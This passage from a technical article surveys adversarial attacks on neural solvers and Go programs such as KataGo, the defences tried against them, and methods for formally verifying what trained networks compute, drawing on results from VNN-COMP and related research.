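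Accuracy therefore fell to chance only at some depths. One cause is that adding rules can make more statements provable but never fewer, so problems with many rules tend to have the answer "yes". A network can lower its loss by counting rules, without any deduction. Balancing the data can remove most of this cue, but the researchers argue that there are countless others and that removing them all is infeasible.

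A shortcut can also be a legitimate algorithm. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) studies finite automata, which read symbols one at a time and move between a fixed number of states (two for parity). The paper proves that transformers can often compute the final state in parallel, using far fewer layers than the input has symbols, and its experiments show that gradient training finds such solutions.

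For parity, the parallel method is to count the ones and then decide whether the count is odd. This can be exact, as with the zigzag of ReLU units, but random examples barely train the second step for unusual counts. Suppose a network is correct for counts from 30 to 70 and wrong for all others. It is right on 99.997% of random 100-bit strings, but anyone can make it fail by choosing a string with 20 ones.

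### Changing a problem while keeping its answer known

In *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) searched directly for inputs on which neural solvers fail. They first tested NeuroSAT, a message-passing network that predicts whether a logical formula made of "or" clauses has an assignment of true and false values that satisfies every clause.

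If an assignment satisfies the formula, the attacker can add or delete terms and the formula stays satisfiable, as long as every clause keeps a term that the assignment makes true. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the attacker can delete terms as long as each clause keeps at least one, and the formula stays unsatisfiable because deletions only make clauses harder to satisfy. The attacker can also add clauses in this case, since the old ones already conflict. The attack chooses its changes with the same relaxation method that solvers use. It lets each term be partly present, follows the gradient that raises NeuroSAT's loss, and then rounds each term to present or absent.

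| Formulas with 10 to 40 variables | NeuroSAT's accuracy | After further training on attacked formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| Changed at random | 86.4% | 87.3% |
| Changed by the attack | 50.0% | 54.0% |

Changing 0.2% of the terms in satisfiable formulas reduced NeuroSAT's accuracy to below 50%. Satisfiability is NP-hard, so we should expect any fast solver to fail on some formulas, but this does not explain why NeuroSAT fails on formulas so close to ones it gets right.

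The second target was the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Suppose we know the best trip and add a city Z. Visiting Z between cities A and B adds a detour of

distance(A, Z) + distance(Z, B) − distance(A, B)

Suppose a new city, Z, is added to a map whose shortest trip through all the cities is known. If the pair of cities with the smallest detour to Z are neighbours on that trip, inserting Z between them gives the new shortest trip. This works because any other trip, with Z taken out, is at least as long as the old shortest one, and its detour to Z is at least as large. Adding five cities under this rule misled one network in most cases where a trip of the requested length existed. A second network, which proposes routes, then gave trips more than 2% longer than the shortest. A simple rule of thumb, which keeps inserting the farthest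 remaining city, does about as well on ordinary maps.

Random changes lowered NeuroSAT's score by less than 3 points, so a test that relied on them would have made it look robust. Random tests also make networks trained to produce legal chess moves look more robust than they are. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) compares several ways of choosing the earlier moves of a game to provoke an illegal one. The strongest method steers the network directly towards illegal moves and usually succeeds far more often than the rest. An attack from earlier research did about as well as playing random moves.

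### Go programs and encircling groups

The best-documented failure of this kind is in the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. A short program can find a group exactly by starting at one stone and following its connections, and can then count the empty points next to the group. Predicting whether a group will survive takes more foresight, but amateurs can do it easily in the positions that follow.

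KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. It learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacking program by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not see its weights.

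The first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. A hand-written rule about when to pass stopped this attack completely, so the researchers trained a second attacker against the repaired program, with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

This attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, it still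 lost 72% of 50 games.

The attacker loses to human amateurs, but people can copy its method. A Go expert on the research team beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games without a computer's help, and also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. Other people have used the method against several other leading programs.

### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon won none of 50 games against a version searching only 32 positions per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

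Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences. The first was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and retraining KataGo against it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small overlapping patches, with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn to judge groups by a local method that fails on large groups.

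| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these attacks used rings, whose shapes differed in ways that matter little to a human defender. The transformer's failure suggests that convolution is not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may never explore such positions. Architecture may still matter, since *ResTNet* (2024) reports that mixing transformer layers into a convolutional network cut the success rate of a ring attack from 70.44% to 23.91%.

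More search also helps KataGo. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research by Tseng and colleagues, the attacker that beat the December 2023 version 65% of the time won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. They also found a weakness unrelated to rings, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and then can't recover because of the rule against repeating a position. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

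The problem seems to have lasted. A 2025 note on KataGo's *Extra Networks* page describes Go networks in general as weak in positions with very large groups or capturing races. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, August 2026) reports that the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even when the program starts with nine extra stones. His remark is not a measured win rate.

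In ordinary play, even the best human Go players need a handicap to beat KataGo. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it with a two-stone handicap in July 2026 (천, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, 2026). He won the match 2–1 (권, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*, 2026).

KataGo now has much stronger networks based on transformers. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, they misread complicated fights less often. The win rates above come from older networks, so they do not show whether the new ones have the same weakness to rings.

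### Training on more varied examples

Many researchers would reply that these networks were trained on too narrow a range of examples. Results from Go partly support this. Training on a known attack defeats it with little computation, and after nine rounds KataGo usually beat all the earlier attackers, provided it did some search. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, if researchers can find a way to generate them with less computation.

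Kelly and colleagues built tests from questions that some model had already got wrong, and the language model GPT-6.2 Astra was consistently right on nearly all the mathematical and algorithmic question groups. But they didn't choose those questions by searching for GPT-6.2 Astra's own mistakes. This matters a lot in Go, where KataGo beat the old attackers and then lost to new ones trained against it.

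More varied training data alone also did little in the logic and satisfiability experiments. Training BERT on problems from both generators left it near chance on the hardest problems from a third generator, and training NeuroSAT on attacked formulas recovered only 4 of the 39 points it had lost. Training on examples that show the reasoning helped more. In *Reasoning in Transformers* (2024), a model that learned individual proof steps and worked with a symbolic proof checker mostly avoided using the number of rules as a cue, while a model that learned to write whole proofs still learned to use it.

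A defender may not need to remove every failure. Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that each additional win took an attacker more computation against the retrained KataGo than against the original, and they think much more training of this kind could make attacks impractical. That would be enough for a game, but the network would still not be exact, and someone could still stumble on a losing position or discover an attack that needs less computation.

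### Whether discrete networks resist attacks better

*From MNIST to ImageNet* (2025) explains that a logic gate network accepts only bits once training has fixed its gates, so its inputs must be rounded. Suppose a pixel's brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Changing the brightness from 0.30 to 0.45 has no effect because both values round to 0, but changing it from 0.49 to 0.51 flips the bit, so rounding turns a change of 0.02 into a change of 1.

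If each input value between 0 and 1 is turned into a bit by comparing it with a threshold, an attacker who can shift every value by 0.02 can flip exactly the bits whose values lie within 0.02 of the threshold. A clean black-and-white scan may have none. A colour photograph from CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, and about 120 would be in range if brightness were evenly spread. Using three thresholds per value would put about 370 of 9,216 bits in range, which is the same proportion, about 4%.

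Some networks learn their thresholds, including the earlier design that *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* describes. Training could in principle move a threshold to a brightness that few pixels have, but the usual loss does not reward this directly.

The effect of a flipped bit depends on the circuit. An image classifier that counts votes over many outputs can still be correct when a few of those outputs are wrong, but in a wide, randomly wired network, one bit near the input can affect almost every output.

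Rounding can also make a network look more robust than it is. A hard threshold has no useful gradient, so an attack that follows gradients may fail for that reason alone. An attacker could instead follow the gradients of the soft network used in training, or use a search that needs no derivatives, as Geisler and colleagues suggest for such models.

There is little direct evidence on how often strong attacks succeed against logic gate networks or other networks with binary values. Recent work has concentrated on proofs. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) measures the time needed to verify robustness across all inputs as the layers get wider. These times don't show whether such networks are more robust than ordinary ones with the same accuracy.

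## Proving what a trained network computes

An attack on a network may fail only because the attack was too weak. Ruling out every error in the network requires a proof that covers all the inputs, and researchers call a program that searches for such proofs a verifier. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) defines two properties that a verifier should have. A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it can prove everything that is true. A sound but incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for a network that is in fact correct.

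Trying every input is sound and complete, and it was enough for modular addition and the Game of Life. Networks with more possible inputs need other methods.

### Bounding a ReLU network

Suppose we want an upper limit on a ReLU network's output when its inputs vary within some range. The difficulty is the bend in each ReLU at zero. The usual relaxation replaces the bent line with a triangle that contains it. If a unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y must satisfy

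y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These constraints are linear, so a linear program (LP) can find the largest output they allow, which the real network can never exceed. If z lies between −1 and 1, the last constraint is y ≤ (z + 1)/2. At z = 0, the true output is 0, but the triangle allows any output up to 0.5.

A loose relaxation only stops the verifier from proving some true statements about the network. It doesn't affect the network's answers, whereas in vertex cover it could lead to a worse solution.

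The slack can grow with depth. Since ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, a layer with two units can copy its input, and a chain of such layers copies it repeatedly. In this example, x ranges from −1 to 1. The table shows the largest final output that the triangles allow when x = 0, where the true output is always 0.

| Layers | Largest output allowed at x = 0 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875 |
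| 10 | 0.999 |

At each layer, the value can move half the remaining distance to 1. After ten layers, the relaxation proves almost nothing about the output at 0 except that it lies between −1 and 1.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large family of verifiers relax each layer separately in this way, and that none of them can give better bounds than the triangles do. Verifiers that solve the dual problem have the same limit. They then used more than 22 years of processor time to compute the best bounds this family could achieve on image classifiers. Each bound gives a size of change to an image that provably cannot alter the network's answer, while a successful attack gives a size that can. The attacks needed changes 1.5 to 5 times as large as the provably safe ones. These results don't show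 whether changes between those two sizes can alter the answer, and a faster or cleverer verifier of the same family would not help much.

### Getting past the triangle

A two-unit example shows how other relaxations can be tighter than the triangle relaxation. Let y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The true maximum of y₁ + y₂ is 2. The triangle relaxation allows 3, because at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 each unit receives 1 and the relaxation lets it output 1.5.

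A semidefinite program (SDP) replaces the numbers with vectors, as in Max-Cut. A ReLU with input z has an output y that is either 0 or z, so it satisfies y² = yz as well as y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, and the SDP can express these products as inner products. The SDP also uses the bound (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)² ≤ 4, which means the two units cannot both receive large inputs. These constraints lower the limit from 3 to 1 + √2, about 2.41. Salman and colleagues note that their barrier does not apply to SDP verifiers, but they did not see how to extend these verifiers to some common operations, such as taking the maximum of several values. Size is another obstacle, because the table of inner products has a row and a column for every unit.

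Keeping a unit's inputs separate, instead of using only their sum, gives the exact answer in this example. Since x₁ is at most 1, y₁ is at most 1 + x₂ and y₂ is at most 1 − x₂, so y₁ + y₂ is at most 2. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) develops a relaxation of this kind, and its fast version proved more than any triangle-based verifier could. The paper also notes that computing the tightest relaxation of a whole network is no easier than solving the original problem.

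### Splitting the problem into cases

A complete verifier can remove the slack by splitting the problem into cases, such as x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 in the copying chain. In each of these cases, every ReLU stays on one side of its bend, so the relaxation is exact. But if n units could be on either side, there may be 2^n cases. Most verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which computes a relaxed bound first and splits a case only if the bound does not settle it.

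Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so we should expect some questions that no verifier can answer in a reasonable time. The problem is hard because a ReLU network can encode a logical formula. For the clause "a or b or c", the unit ReLU(1 − a − b − c) outputs 1 if all three bits are 0, and 0 otherwise. All such units can output 0 at once exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

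The inputs must also be bits, and the network can enforce this with the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If the verifier relaxes every unit, it can set every x to one half. Each three-variable clause then adds up to 1.5, so it counts as satisfied. The ReLU's input is 0 and can range from −1 to 1, so its triangle relaxation allows an output of 0.5, which makes the expression 0. One half therefore meets the bit constraint, and the verifier cannot use the relaxation alone to show that any formula of this kind is unsatisfiable. It has to split cases, as it would for the halves on the vertex cover triangle.

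### What current verifiers can prove

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 100 networks that encode such formulas, with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers settled all of them.

Progress is clearest on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 ReLU units. Salman and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the verifier Reluplex could take several hours to answer one question about a network of this size. In 2026, three verifiers settled all 186 questions with a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that uses relaxations without splitting, proved only 54 of the 139.

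Image classifiers are harder to verify, even when researchers train them to make verification easier. The competition report describes six such networks, each tested on 10,000 images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, ran out of time on 5% of all questions and on 14.3% of those for one network. That network classified 85.4% of the images correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 60.3% that the classification was correct and would remain so under small changes in brightness. The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights, far fewer than current language models have.

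These proofs also depend on the verifier being free of bugs. In the main part of the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions and got one wrong. Vibecheck, which its developers built with Claude Code in two months, came second with 3,108 and no recorded errors. But NeuralSAT, an established verifier, had 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples by the organisers' count. The organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, but see requiring this as a longer-term goal.

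### Asking a SAT solver about a circuit

Once training has fixed the gates of a logic gate network, every value in it is a bit, so verifying it doesn't require triangles. A program can translate each gate into clauses. For example, c = a AND b becomes "a or not c", "b or not c" and "c or not a or not b". A SAT solver then searches for values that satisfy every clause, or proves that none exist.

This gives a direct test of exactness if we have a trusted circuit for the same task. We feed the same input bits to both circuits and add clauses requiring at least one output bit to differ. If the solver proves this impossible, the trained circuit is correct on every input. Chip designers use the same method to compare two versions of a circuit, although it can be very slow for multiplication.

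*Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* uses SAT solving to check fairness and robustness. Both properties compare the circuit's answers for two inputs, so the researchers encode two copies of the circuit. For fairness, the two inputs must match in everything except a protected attribute such as gender. For robustness, each numerical attribute may differ by a few steps. The researchers write numbers as 1s followed by 0s, so the third of five levels is 11100, and a change of one step flips one bit.

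The circuit predicts the class with the most output 1s. To compare these counts using only clauses, the researchers add sorting circuits that move the 1s in each group to the front. They then require the two copies to predict different classes and the first copy's confidence, which is the winning class's share of all the output 1s, to be above a threshold. If the solver finds no such pair, then no prediction above the threshold can change in the forbidden way, even for people not in the data.

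The tests used five datasets about credit, income, law exams and reoffending, with 1,000 to 195,665 records. For every size and dataset, the researchers trained five circuits with three layers of 50 to 300 gates each. They allowed eight hours to find the lowest safe threshold for each circuit. The fairness searches all finished on four of the datasets. On the fifth, German Credit, the search finished for only one circuit with more than 100 gates per layer, which had 150. German Credit has the fewest records but the most attributes, and the researchers think the number of input bits affects the solving time. Widening the output layer also slowed the solver much more than widening the earlier layers.

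A guarantee that applies above a confidence threshold is useful only if some inputs reach that threshold. When the researchers allowed changes of four or five steps on Adult, an income dataset, no input did. The circuits were also small, with at most 900 gates, compared with about 3 million in the 12-layer image classifiers that Yousefi and colleagues trained.

### Extracting a program

It may be easier to extract a readable program from a network and prove the program correct. In 2024, Eric Michaud and colleagues introduced MIPS, which automatically extracts programs from small recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. MIPS converts the network's internal states into whole numbers, finds the rules for moving between them and writes the result as Python code. It produced working programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks.

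A proof about such a program applies to the network only if the program always gives the same output as the network. The rules decoded from SATNet solved 4 by 4 puzzles that the network itself got wrong, so a proof about those rules would have misrepresented the network.

Proving that a trained network agrees with an algorithm is easiest when the network's internal states are discrete, as in the one that Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained for shortest paths. When the states are real-valued, as in the networks that Papazov and colleagues trained, the proof may depend on an unproved assumption about how far those values can drift.

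Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a weaker goal in 2024, which was to prove a lower limit on the network's accuracy directly from its weights. They studied 151 small transformers trained to output the largest of several numbers, and compared 102 ways of constructing a proof. Trying every input gives the tightest limit but the longest proof. Understanding how the network works allows shorter proofs, because one argument about a group of inputs can replace many separate checks. The main obstacle was small, unexplained irregularities in the weights. A proof has to allow for the worst case for each one, and these worst-case errors add up. The same difficulty explains why the error bound that Yip and colleagues computed from the weights of a modular addition network was so much larger than the real error.

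*Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization* (Ghoukasian and Kratsios, 2026) presents MACCHIATO, a method that learns a circuit first and then builds a ReLU network from it. For bits a and b, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes AND, a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1) computes OR, and a + b − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1) computes XOR. The network agrees with the circuit by construction, but it does not come from gradient descent.

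MACCHIATO learns from part of a truth table. It first estimates each bit's influence, which is how often flipping that bit changes the answer. It then fits a small circuit to the most influential bits, using a standard program for simplifying logic. The next round does the same for the errors that remain, and XOR gates combine the corrections.

The paper also limits the share of the truth table that the network gets wrong. Suppose there are B input bits, m rounds and T random examples, and each round's correction depends on at most log₂ B bits. If the influence estimates also identify the right bits, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

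√(m(B + log(m/δ))/T)

This guarantees only approximate correctness. A function that is wrong on even one input has an error of at least 2^(−B), so the formula can prove exactness only when T is larger than roughly 4^B, the square of the number of possible inputs. The construction therefore proves which function the network computes, but not that this function is the intended one.

The influence estimates require pairs of examples that differ in a single bit, which become rare as inputs get longer. Among 10,000 random inputs, there are about 950 such pairs at 20 bits but only one or two at 30 bits. In the paper's experiments, MACCHIATO performed better than ordinary trained networks in several settings with little data, and worse in others.

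### Checking each answer

For some tasks, a separate program can check every answer, so nobody needs a proof about the network. The table shows what the check requires and what it proves.

| Task | What must accompany the answer | What the check proves |
|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Nothing | The grid follows all the rules |
| Shortest path | A number for each node | No route is shorter |
| Vertex cover | A weight for each edge | No cover is smaller than a certain size |
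| Max-Cut | A number for each node, such as OptGNN provides | No cut is larger than a certain size |
| Satisfiable formula | Values for the variables | The formula can be satisfied |
| Unsatisfiable formula | A step-by-step refutation, possibly very long | No values satisfy it |

The numbers for shortest paths and the weights for vertex cover are both solutions of a second LP, called the dual, whose best value equals the original LP's. They can therefore always prove a discrete answer optimal if the relaxation is tight, but may fail to do so if there is an integrality gap.

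Addition, comparison and parity don't benefit much from certificates because recomputing the answer is fast. Digit sums give a quick partial check on arithmetic, since a whole number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder after division by 9. The numbers 127 and 82 both leave 1, so their product must also leave 1. GPT-5.2's answer of 10,314 leaves 0, so this check would have caught the mistake. It would miss any error that is a multiple of 9, such as one caused by swapping two digits.

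A certificate can also justify a single step in a longer search. Li and Hai apply their method to five problems, including the knapsack problem, in which the goal is to maximize the total value of the packed items within a weight limit. Suppose we already have a packing worth 100, and an LP shows that any packing with a certain item is worth at most 97. Then no best packing contains that item, so the solver can discard it. A trained predictor can suggest which items to test, and a bad suggestion wastes time but doesn't make the answer wrong.

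Certificates that are valid separately may not be valid together. In a graph with one edge, one smallest cover omits the left node and another omits the right, but omitting both nodes would leave the edge uncovered. Li and Hai's program therefore checks each certificate again on the reduced problem, unless the certificates preserve every best solution. If the remaining problem has no solution or takes too long to solve, a conventional algorithm takes over. Some fallback is always necessary because a checker can reject the network's wrong answers but can't make it produce right ones.

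### When rounding breaks a proof

Most verifiers analyze networks as if they computed with real numbers, but computers run them in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after every operation. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000, because the nearest representable numbers are 8 apart. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1. A proof that a unit always outputs 1 could therefore be correct for real numbers but wrong for the actual program.

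Different machines may add the same numbers in different orders and get slightly different results. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the entries twice, once strictly and once allowing counterexamples to miss by up to a millionth. The allowance raised the number of incorrect results for one verifier, NNV, from 0 to 19.

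The allowance slightly changes the property being checked, so one verifier could correctly prove the original property while another found a "counterexample" that violates only the loosened version. The 2026 rules therefore let a counterexample overturn a proof only if it violates the property without the allowance when the organisers run the network in a fixed setup. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scoring reproducible but does not settle the correct answer in borderline cases.

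Rounding may also explain a strange result from 2026. SuperSimple received credit for proving 31 of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas and gave 14 incorrect results on the same set. If the networks resemble the construction described earlier, relaxation without splitting should prove none of these formulas. The relaxed bound in that construction lies exactly on the threshold, so a tiny rounding error in the wrong direction would look like a proof.

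Some verifiers, such as PyRAT, widen their bounds to allow for rounding error. Exact discrete networks can avoid this error. A logic circuit has no real numbers to round, and a ReLU network computes exactly in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic if its weights and values are all whole numbers below about 16.8 million. If a network only approximates such weights, rounding can still change its result when the output is close to a threshold.

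### What the proof is about

Meng and colleagues stress that verification needs a precise statement of what the network should do. Addition has one, since the output must equal a + b for every pair of valid inputs. The ACAS Xu properties describe what a network should or should not advise only in certain situations, so a network can satisfy all of them and still give bad advice in situations that none of them covers.

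For ordinary language, researchers usually have to verify a substitute for the property they care about. One competition benchmark, safeNLP, includes a network meant to recognise when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot. The researchers generated rewordings of each question, used a language model to turn every version into 30 numbers, treated as a point, and drew the smallest box containing these points. The verifier has to prove that the network gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The best verifiers proved this for 418 of the benchmark's 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

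A counterexample in one of these boxes may not correspond to any real sentence, and a user may ask whether the chatbot is a robot in words that fall outside every box. Nobody has a complete definition of the ways to ask this question, so no proof can show that the network recognises all of them.
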